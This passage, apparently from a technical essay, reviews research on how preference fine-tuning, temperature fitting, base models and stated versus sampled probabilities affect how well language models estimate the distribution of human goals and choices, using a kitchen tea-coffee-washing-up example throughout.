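Changing the temperature cannot repair the washing-up column, because it leaves the goals in the same order and washing up is now first when it should be last. The last column has the right order, but a single temperature cannot fully repair it either, because restoring the odds of tea over coffee takes a temperature of 4.9 and restoring the odds of coffee over washing up takes 3.5.

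Even with a reward for typical text, the program has to apply the temperature to each wording before grouping the wordings by goal, because raters see wordings and not goals. Suppose the model splits tea's 0.5 evenly among five wordings, and coffee and washing up have one wording each. Raising each wording's probability to the power of 2.5 and renormalizing leaves tea with a total of 0.19, against 0.59 for coffee and 0.22 for washing up. If the program applies a temperature of 2.5 to each wording and then adds up the probabilities for each goal, it recovers the original prior. If it adds them up first, it gets 0.28 for tea, 0.43 for coffee and 0.29 for washing up. Counts of sampled answers grouped by goal already combine the wordings, so a program that has kept only those counts can't make this repair.

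### Early evidence from large models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known. Xiao and colleagues credit it with the first observation that a model was well calibrated after learning to predict text but poorly calibrated after RLHF.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration result. They describe the review as illustrative, not complete, but an engineer who wants to know how well calibrated a current model is will probably have to measure it.

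*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), published a year before the GPT-4 report, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The versions with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on all three evaluations.

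The 2.5 in the kitchen example comes from this result. If the reward had raised every probability to the same power, we would expect a single temperature to work across several tests, as it did here. This doesn't show that raters' taste for typical text was the cause, because the same fix would work for anything else that sharpened all the distributions by a similar amount. Kadavath and colleagues ran only a quick experiment, and they warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

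### Why predicting text calibrates meanings

Training scores a base model's predictions one token at a time and does not score goals or answers, so it is not obvious why the model should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues, who found base models well calibrated in experiments with sampled answers, also offer an explanation.

Suppose that on a certain group of questions a model puts a total of 0.7 on the wordings of its favorite answer, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Counting only the split between the favorite answer and everything else, the average penalty is

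$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probabilities of all the wordings of its top answer until they totaled 0.6, its penalty would fall to 0.673. This adjustment is simple enough that a large model trained for a long time on varied text should already have learned it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty.

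The proof leaves open whether real models learn these adjustments, which is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make tea answers rarer overall, it has to change the probability of its first token, which requires an internal estimate of how likely it is to give a tea answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can accurately estimate, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

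They tested this on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The large failures came mainly when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

The wider set of experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, and each prompt contained five worked examples. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Answering in a full sentence did not harm the base models' calibration. Among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

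The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with both that tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and worse than the other two. This fits the explanation, because supervised training still penalizes the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, and DPO does not.

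Step-by-step reasoning damaged the calibration of both base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Base models that reasoned were underconfident, but they were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the reasoning caused the underconfidence.

The explanation has two limits for a goal prior. First, it covers only the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the whole distribution to be calibrated, because that would require a separate adjustment for every possible list of probabilities, which is far too many for a model to learn. Second, it applies only to text like the training text, and the training text is a skewed record of what people do in kitchens.

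### Studies that blame something else

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that the harm came before RLHF, from training on instructions. They started with LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta, and measured its calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction training generally made calibration worse. Alpaca, a set of instructions that a GPT model generated from 175 examples, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers did less, and so did training a small set of extra parameters instead of the whole model. When they then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca, the calibration error did not rise significantly.

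This result is a fair challenge to the usual account, but it comes from a mild test of RLHF. They used the small-set method, which their own results show limits the damage, and they started with a model whose calibration was already damaged.

The result also seems to conflict with the supervised Mistral model's better calibration. The amount and variety of data may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes over a small set of instructions, and calibration usually got worse with each pass. The logarithmic penalty pushes a model towards calibration on the data it trains on, but calibration on other material can suffer if that data is narrow and the model sees it repeatedly.

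Mukobi and colleagues also used LLaMA-7B and got mixed results. They measured calibration on exam questions with lettered options, as the average squared gap between the probability the model gave an option and how often that option was right.

| Starting point | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B base model | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after instruction training | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

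RLHF improved the base model's calibration, but the average reward did not rise significantly in that run, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of successful RLHF. Starting from the instruction-trained model, RLHF did raise the reward, and calibration got slightly worse. The square roots of the two figures correspond to typical gaps of about 9 percentage points before RLHF and 10 after.

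In the table, instruction training also cut the error by more than half, which contradicts Zhu and colleagues. Mukobi and colleagues used about 12,000 demonstrations from a different collection. The label "instruction-trained" is therefore a poor guide to a model's calibration.

SuperHF, their alternative to RLHF, generates a batch of answers (16, for example), picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains on it as ordinary text, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They suggest that SuperHF improved calibration because it kept the logarithmic penalty used in ordinary text training, which is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation.

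Together, these studies support the claim that training that maximizes a reward, such as RLHF, tends to make a model overconfident. The size of the effect depends on the penalty, the data and the starting model. Instruction training can improve or worsen calibration.

### Scores, samples and stated numbers

Preference fine-tuning distorts token probabilities most directly. The effect is easy to see in the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, where one token is the whole answer. When a whole sequence is scored, the effect also depends on how raters feel about each wording, so a phrase such as "descale the kettle" can lose probability just because it sounds dull.

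Sampling has the same bias and can also miss rare goals. A higher sampling temperature recovers some of them. But it applies to every token, including those that serve only grammar, so a temperature high enough to recover the rare goals can also produce nonsense.

Fine-tuning affects a number less when the model writes it out. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model would write "40%", "50%" or "60%" for tea with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Raising these probabilities to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "50%" a probability of 0.74 and each of the others 0.13. The model now writes "50%" more often, but the average is still 50%. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the frequencies of their sampled answers.

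If raters prefer confident answers, stated numbers have no such protection, because the training directly favors "90%" over "50%". Adjusting the token probabilities of the goals doesn't change the written number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to reward confident guessing.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer, where a model may be right to put 0.98 on one option. Testing a model on such questions can't show whether it concentrates probability on the most common goal, as Wagner and Abend describe, so a model could pass every calibration test here and still give a goal prior that is much too narrow.

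### Fitting a temperature

The easiest repair is to fit a temperature to held-out data, meaning examples the engineer sets aside for this purpose. Each example needs a description of a situation and a record of what the person did next. The program tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest average −ln *p(g)*, where *g* is the goal the person had.

Suppose 100 people enter the kitchen, and 50 make tea, 30 make coffee and 20 wash up. The sharpened prior gives these goals probabilities of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07. The average negative log probability of the observed goals is 1.16 at a temperature of 1, 1.03 at 2.5 and 1.04 at 4, so the program would choose 2.5, which gives the lowest average.

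If the base model's weights are public too, the engineer can check whether a temperature is the right tool. By the formula for the optimum,

$$\ln p(g) - \ln p_0(g) = \frac{r(g)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities shows how much the training favored each goal. If the engineer plots the fine-tuned log-probabilities against the base ones and the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 will fix them. A goal far above the line has received a reward of its own, like washing up in the earlier table. This only compares the two models, and the base model may also be wrong about people.

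Xiao and colleagues compared fitted temperatures with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the right letters for 3,000 exam questions. They tested both on four open models, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO. The table gives the top-answer error, which is the usual ECE, and the all-options error, which measures the gap between the probability given to each option and how often that option is right, averaged over the four options. "Same exams" means new questions from the three collections used for training, and "new exam" means a fourth collection. Each cell lists the errors for the original model, the fitted temperature and the retrained model, in that order.

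| Model | Top answer, same exams | Top answer, new exam | All options, same exams | All options, new exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 | 0.095 / 0.034 / 0.058 | 0.065 / 0.051 / 0.038 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 | 0.098 / 0.049 / 0.058 | 0.056 / 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 | 0.087 / 0.036 / 0.080 | 0.133 / 0.120 / 0.064 |
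| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 | 0.091 / 0.040 / 0.071 | 0.110 / 0.091 / 0.061 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the top-answer error, which is lower with retraining than with a fitted temperature for every model on the same exams. The all-options columns are more relevant to a goal prior. In those columns, the fitted temperature gives the lower error for every model on the same exams, but retraining does better on the new exam for three of the four. The temperature is a single number, and anything more elaborate would be hard to justify for a goal prior without trying the temperature first.

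A temperature can also transfer poorly to a new exam. For Olmo 2-7B, the temperature fitted on the first three exams removed more than half of the top-answer error on those exams, but only about an eighth of the error on the fourth. A temperature fitted on exam questions is therefore a poor choice for kitchens, where the right amount of uncertainty is quite different.

### Retraining on what people do

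Calibration-aware fine-tuning could work for goals if the engineer replaced the exam questions with records of situations and the goals people had in them. When many people in similar situations want different things, the logarithmic penalty is lowest when the model's probability for each goal matches the share of people who had it. Unlike a temperature, this fine-tuning can also correct a wrong order, such as washing up ahead of tea. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the retrained models were slightly more accurate than the originals, and judges liked their answers about as much.

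When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, Llama-3.1-Tulu's accuracy on the same exams rose from 62% to 83%, but its top-answer calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler training. When they trained only for low calibration error, the model ended up guessing at random, with an error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

Another approach teaches the model to produce answers in given proportions. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on requests for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. In one version, the training examples were numbers drawn from that distribution. In the other, the program worked out the correct probability of every next token. After the tokens *s* written so far, the target for the next token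 *v* is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers beginning with } s, v}{\text{total probability of answers beginning with } s}$$

If the goals "make tea", "make coffee" and "wash up" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first token should be "make" with probability 0.8 and "wash" with 0.2. After "make", the next token should be "tea" with probability 0.625 and "coffee" with 0.375.

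Both versions worked about equally well. On kinds of distribution absent from the training data, they cut the typical distance between the samples and their target by a median factor of two to four. No single temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and the right spread. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, only one of the 12 original models, the smallest Qwen, beat both of its trained versions.

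The effect carried over to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. Among 100 answers from Qwen3-14B, the share that were distinct rose from 11% to 49% with exact token targets and to 36% with sampled numbers. More varied answers would help with finding rare goals, but the test had no correct distribution of cities, so the wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. Learning to follow a distribution also doesn't teach the model how common a particular goal is, such as wanting tea.

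The training substantially lowered average scores on school mathematics, perhaps because the models had practiced giving short answers without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied answers to creative requests after training, but their usefulness score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 when it was trained with exact targets and to 2.6 when it was trained with sampled numbers. An engineer could avoid these losses by using a separate copy of the model for the prior and leaving the assistant unchanged.

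### A reward that would ruin a goal prior

Some repairs for factual questions would make a goal prior worse. Yu and colleagues train a model so that its sampled answers agree with each other when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. They sample eight answers to a question and give each one a reward for being correct, plus a second reward:

$$Q\,a + (1 - Q)(1 - a)$$

*Q* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* is the share of the other seven answers that mean the same thing. The reward is higher for a correct answer when more of the others match it, and for a wrong answer when fewer do.

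This improved calibration on four sets of factual questions. Confidence here is exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy of the sampled answers. The average calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.130 for a Mistral model. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original models on most of the question sets.

Now suppose a developer uses this reward for goals and counts an answer as correct if it names what the person went on to do. If a share *s* of people have the goal, the average second reward for naming it is

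$$s\,a + (1-s)(1-a) = (1-s) + (2s-1)\,a$$

The reward keeps rising as *s* moves further from one half, whether more answers agree or fewer do. Coffee at 0.3 and washing up at 0.2 would both lose probability, however rare they already were. If 60% of people wanted tea, the model would learn to answer "tea" every time. The reward for being correct also pushes the model in this direction.

Yu and colleagues designed the method for questions with known answers, and it works as intended on those. Using the same training on goals would remove the uncertainty that a prior has to express.

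### Using a base model for the prior

An engineer can avoid the effects of preference fine-tuning by taking the prior from a base model and using a fine-tuned model for the conversation. The main support for this comes from Nakkiran and colleagues' results, which also suggest putting a few worked examples in the prompt and leaving out reasoning. A fine-tuned model can still group the answers by meaning. Qwen3-14B did this for the base models' answers in their trivia experiments, where its own calibration did not matter.

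The request has to look like text that someone might have written, because a base model continues a document instead of following instructions. One option is a log of earlier visits to the kitchen, with the time and purpose of each, that stops where the next purpose should appear. The model can pick up the household's habits from these examples. But if most of them are about tea, the prior will lean towards tea, so the engineer should take the examples from real records or at least vary their order and content.

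A base model estimates the probability of the catch-all goal poorly if the prompt lists that goal as a lettered option. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in exam questions with "none of the above", their 52-billion-parameter base model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Increasing the number of worked examples from five to 20 did not help. In a kitchen, the same error would leave too little probability for an unlisted goal such as feeding the cat. It is safer to let the base model name goals freely and to use the Good–Turing estimate for the catch-all.

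## Which method comes closest to what people do

To compare the methods directly, researchers need situations where many people chose differently and the share who made each choice was recorded, as in opinion surveys. If 55% of people gave one answer and 45% gave another, a good method should return 0.55 and 0.45. In such comparisons on opinions, book preferences and economic games, the probabilities that a model writes out as numbers have usually come closest to the recorded shares.

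### Opinions and books

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had five models predict how groups of people answered multiple-choice questions from three datasets. OpinionQA supplied 100 contentious questions from surveys of Americans, with answers split by party, sex and race. GlobalOpinionQA supplied 100 questions on which countries disagreed strongly. For the third, they asked 346 people to rate, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read books from a set of 235 on New York Times lists.

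The study got a distribution from each model in three ways: by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, by having the model write a row of 30 simulated answers, and by asking it for percentages. The 30 answers are not independent samples, because the model can see the answers it has already written and balance the next one against them.

The first test used a biased coin, with the bias given in the prompt. If the prompt gives heads a probability of 0.7, the token "H" should also have a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were far from the given bias, although the model only had to copy the number. The rows the model wrote and the percentages it stated were much closer.

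The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers over all three datasets. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 answers | Letter probabilities, fitted temperature | Letter probabilities, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.495 |
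| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Stated percentages did best for all of them, and raw letter probabilities did worse than giving every answer equal probability for all three models that returned them. A fitted temperature halved GPT-4's error, so its letter probabilities contained useful information but were much too concentrated. Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized the distance from the human answers they were scoring against, so 0.273 is a best case. Even a temperature chosen this way hardly helped Llama 3.

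The row of answers is also limited by its length. Even thirty draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so a longer row might close part of the gap.

Even the smallest of these distances is large for a goal prior. Suppose the true kitchen prior is 0.50 for tea, 0.30 for coffee and 0.20 for washing up, and a program uses 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20, a distance of 0.23 from the true prior. After the person fills the kettle, the program gives tea 0.35 and coffee 0.57, when it should give tea 0.61 and coffee 0.31.

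People did worse at this task than four of the five models. On the two American datasets, paid crowd workers' estimates of the percentages were 0.250 from the truth, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages.

The books were the hardest test. When the prompt named only the group, such as Democrats, GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.248 from the real ratings, while giving every rating equal probability did better, at 0.223. Some of this error came from small samples. Each group had only about 18 ratings per book, so even a perfect prediction would have missed by roughly 0.15. But the predictions also reflected stereotypes. On average, the models gave Democrats a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book, when the real share was 33%. Adding five similar books with their real ratings to the prompt reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.208. An engineer with records from a few similar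 kitchens should therefore include them in the prompt, and be wary of descriptions such as "a busy mother of three".

### Asking the same question many times

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested independent requests, which is how a program would normally sample goals. In one experiment, GPT-4o was asked to pick one of three options according to their probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same as in the kitchen prior. It picked the first option in 98% of 200 requests. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of requests.

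A higher temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the top option led the second by more than 14 units of log-probability. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Six changes to the prompt, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, left the average distance from the target at 0.43 or more. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead, the distance fell to 0.03, though the model only had to repeat numbers from the prompt.

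Their survey experiment is better evidence about people. They described 100 imaginary Americans to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked how each would answer 100 survey questions. The distribution of the pooled answers was 0.46 away from the real one. When they instead asked for the whole distribution in a single request, the result was 0.22 away. The single request still did better when the descriptions were drawn from the actual respondents.

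In a separate check with 50 repeated requests, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Real people also repeat their opinions, so this consistency isn't a fault in itself. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between requests cut 21% from the pooled error, which is the real fault.

Base models sampled more accurately than their instruction-tuned versions. On five artificial targets, the average distance from the target was 0.19 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. But every base model missed the researchers' threshold of 0.20 on both targets with five unequal options. The test may be unfair to base models, because they haven't been trained to follow an instruction to sample.

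Fine-tuning could also correct the sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) draw a group of answers to one prompt and compare their frequencies with a target distribution, which the engineer still has to supply. They reward each answer according to whether its outcome came up too often or too rarely. If 8 of 10 answers were "tea" and the target was 5, the training would make "tea" less likely. Rewarding the group as a whole wouldn't work, because every answer would get the same reward, and the training method subtracts the group's average, leaving zero for each.

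### When human data is available

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared stated distributions with repeated answers on three surveys, about health and science, American opinion, and values around the world. Its score is based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make two distributions match. A perfect match scores 100.

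Averaged over five models, stated distributions scored 80.1 and repeated answers scored 64.0. The sampling was weak, with only five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, so every share was a multiple of 0.2. Using five paraphrases of the question instead scored 64.1. The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, scored about the same with stated distributions (70.6) and repeated answers (71.6), so the advantage of stated distributions may depend on the model being capable.

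Kambhatla and colleagues then used questions with known human answers to fit a regression that corrects a model's probability for an answer. On new questions, the scores after correction were 85.1 for stated distributions and 84.6 for both kinds of repeated answers. They conclude that the choice of method matters less when human data is available for the correction, and that 1 to 10 known distributions can be enough.

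The near-tie may partly be an effect of the regression used to correct the scores. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, 9 of the 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, across four models and all three methods, probably because the regression often gave the same output whatever the model had answered. A correction like that can make a poor prior safer by flattening it, but the engineer can't use it to find out which goals are common.

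### Games and personality tests

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) updates the comparison with models from as late as July 2026. It compares simulated distributions, which pool many predictions about individuals, with stated distributions, which the model gives in answer to a single question about the population. Of the nine tasks, three used economic games, such as deciding how much money to give to another player, three used answers to a personality questionnaire, and three asked for people's personality scores or ages.

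The table gives the Wasserstein distance of the simulated distribution, then the stated distribution, from the human distribution for three of the tasks. The game distances are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others are on the questionnaire's five-point scale.

| Model | First move in a game | One answer, given the person's demographics | One answer, given the person's other 49 | Tasks where stating was closer |
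|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 / 8.9 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 / 6.5 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 8 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 / 5.4 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.44 | 7 of 9 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 / 32.3 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.87 | 0 of 9 |

The first move in a game is the closest of the nine tasks to a goal prior, because the model is given the situation but nothing about the person. All 13 general-purpose models tested both ways came closer to what people do when they stated the distribution than when they simulated players, because the simulated players were too alike. In the game about giving money away, the simulated players from all nine proprietary models were exactly the same distance from the human results, 25.8, probably because each model chose the same amount every time.

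The order changed when the simulation could use a person's other 49 answers. The simulation then beat the stated distribution for 12 of the 13 models. A single question about the population can't use those answers. So a program that has data on the habits of the person in the kitchen should include that data in the prompt, even if it then asks the model to state a distribution.

Centaur-70B is a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and its simulations were closer to human answers than its stated distributions were on all nine tasks. The standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of that of human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Huang, Xie and colleagues describe the reversal as a tendency of models specialized in human behavior, but Centaur is the only clear case. For the other three specialized models tested both ways, simulation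 was closer on only three to five of the nine tasks.

Centaur shows that sampling can work when a model has learned from real choices. But on eight of the nine tasks, the distributions that Claude Opus 5 stated were closer to the human ones than Centaur's simulations were.

A goal prior also has to shift in the right direction when the situation changes, for example towards coffee in the morning. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares how well language models judge the effects found in studies of people with how well they reproduce those effects in simulation. Every model was better at judging. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, scored 0.847 for judging and 0.453 for simulating. Depending on the model, 21% to 35% of the simulated effects went in the wrong direction.

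### Three hundred airports

Surveys and questionnaires offer a handful of options, but in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 300 American airports. They asked where a traveler would fly over the next 12 months, with a probability for each destination. They used nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and repeated the request 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. They also checked their findings on lists of 300 restaurants and 300 household products.

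A pilot with Llama-3.3-70B compared asking the model to state a distribution over destinations with asking it for one destination at a time, for a traveler leaving Indianapolis. When asked for one destination at a time, the model answered Chicago O'Hare all 300 times at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, 97% of the answers were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport. A single stated distribution covered about 35 destinations. Token probabilities were ruled out because scoring every airport would have taken 300 to 900 runs of the model per distribution.

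Across the nine models, only 40% of the lists of stated probabilities had a total between 0.95 and 1.05. The typical total was 0.81 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.29 with Llama-3.1-8B. The program rescaled every list to sum to one.

The most probable destinations settled within a few requests, while the rare ones kept changing. For Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named 19 destinations in its first list and 32 across all 20 lists. Averaging several stated lists would therefore help most with rare goals. The other 268 airports still had no probability, so a program that used these numbers as a prior would need to give every airport a minimum probability.

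The models disagreed with one another much more than Huang, Diggans and colleagues expected. The researchers measured the disagreement using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 405B instead of 8B | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B instead of 8B | 0.47 |
| Llama 405B instead of 70B | 0.36 |
| A traveler of a different age | 0.33 |
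| A regional airport instead of a hub | 0.31 |
| A traveler with a different education | 0.26 |
| Describing the traveler at all | 0.13 |

The 70B and 405B models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the traveler descriptions. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. But the prompt changes in the table describe different travelers, who may really want to go to different places, rather than rewording the same description. In a separate test, five paraphrases of the prompt changed summary measures, such as the highest probability and the number of destinations, by about 5% to 15%.

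Two other results weaken the conclusion. The gap between the 70B and 405B models is statistically indistinguishable in size from the effects of age and airport. Two runs of the 8B model differed by 0.48 on average, about as much as the 8B model differed from the 70B, so noise may account for much of its apparent disagreement. For the two larger models, the difference between runs was only 0.17 and 0.15, so their disagreement with each other looks real.

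These results don't measure accuracy, because the study has no record of where people flew. The pilot's single answers were perfectly stable at the lower temperature, but they are not a good account of how people travel. A method can also cover 35 destinations and still give them the wrong probabilities.

If two models' priors are a total variation distance *d* apart, at least one of them is *d*/2 or more from the truth. Suppose one model gives tea, coffee and washing up probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The distance between the priors is 0.2, so at least one is off by 0.1 or more. An engineer can run this check without any human data, but it can't detect errors that both models share.

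### What the model would write and what it estimates

These results are compatible with Hu and Levy's advice to read token probabilities instead of prompting, because the two sides measured different things. Token probabilities show what a model would write, which is what Hu and Levy needed to test its knowledge of language. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) uses them similarly, to study how producing language differs from interpreting it. The survey experiments were meant to estimate what people would answer. A model can put 0.98 on the letter for tea and still write "tea 50%", and the two numbers can both be right, since the first is the probability that the model itself answers tea and the second is its estimate of how many people would.

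The tests also differed. Hu and Levy mostly tested rankings, whereas Meister and colleagues scored the probabilities themselves, and only those that chat models gave to answer letters. Fine-tuning tends to make these probabilities more extreme. The experiment by Meister and colleagues has no bearing on the strongest case for token probabilities, which uses a base model continuing ordinary text.

### From surveys to goals

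None of these experiments had models infer what a person was trying to do. Models will probably repeat themselves about goals too, since models from several companies gave nearly the same answer each time when asked repeatedly for random numbers, opinions, game moves or airports. An engineer who asks a chat model 50 times why someone has walked into the kitchen should expect the same answer, such as "to make tea", nearly every time, even if the prompt asks about an imagined person.

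The accuracy of stated numbers is less likely to carry over to goals in kitchens. Newspapers and polling organizations publish survey results as percentages, so a model may partly be reproducing published figures, and no such figures exist for kitchen goals. The book ratings were new data, and GPT-4 predicted them better than equal probabilities did only when the prompt included real examples. The game results are more encouraging, because they measured what people did instead of their opinions, and the stated distributions were much closer to that behavior than the simulated ones.

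Survey options are also few, fixed and complete, and researchers have already worded them so that they don't overlap. Most of them lie on a scale, so under Wasserstein distance "somewhat likely" counts as nearly right when the answer is "very likely". Goals like making coffee and making tea don't lie on a scale, and an assistant that prepares for the wrong drink gets no partial credit.

A goal prior describes one person in one situation, which a survey of a population may not capture. If a survey finds that half of people want tea, everyone may want it half the time, or half of them may always want it and the rest never do. In the second case, 0.5 is a poor prior for anyone whose habits the program could have learned.

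Accuracy also depends on the population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared stated distributions with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. Writing the prompt in the local language usually helped. For questions about China, it raised the average across models from 0.812 to 0.837. The study used only stated distributions, so it can't show whether another method would have done better. A household assistant in Cairo would probably start with a worse prior than one in Chicago, but the engineer could try prompting for it in Arabic.
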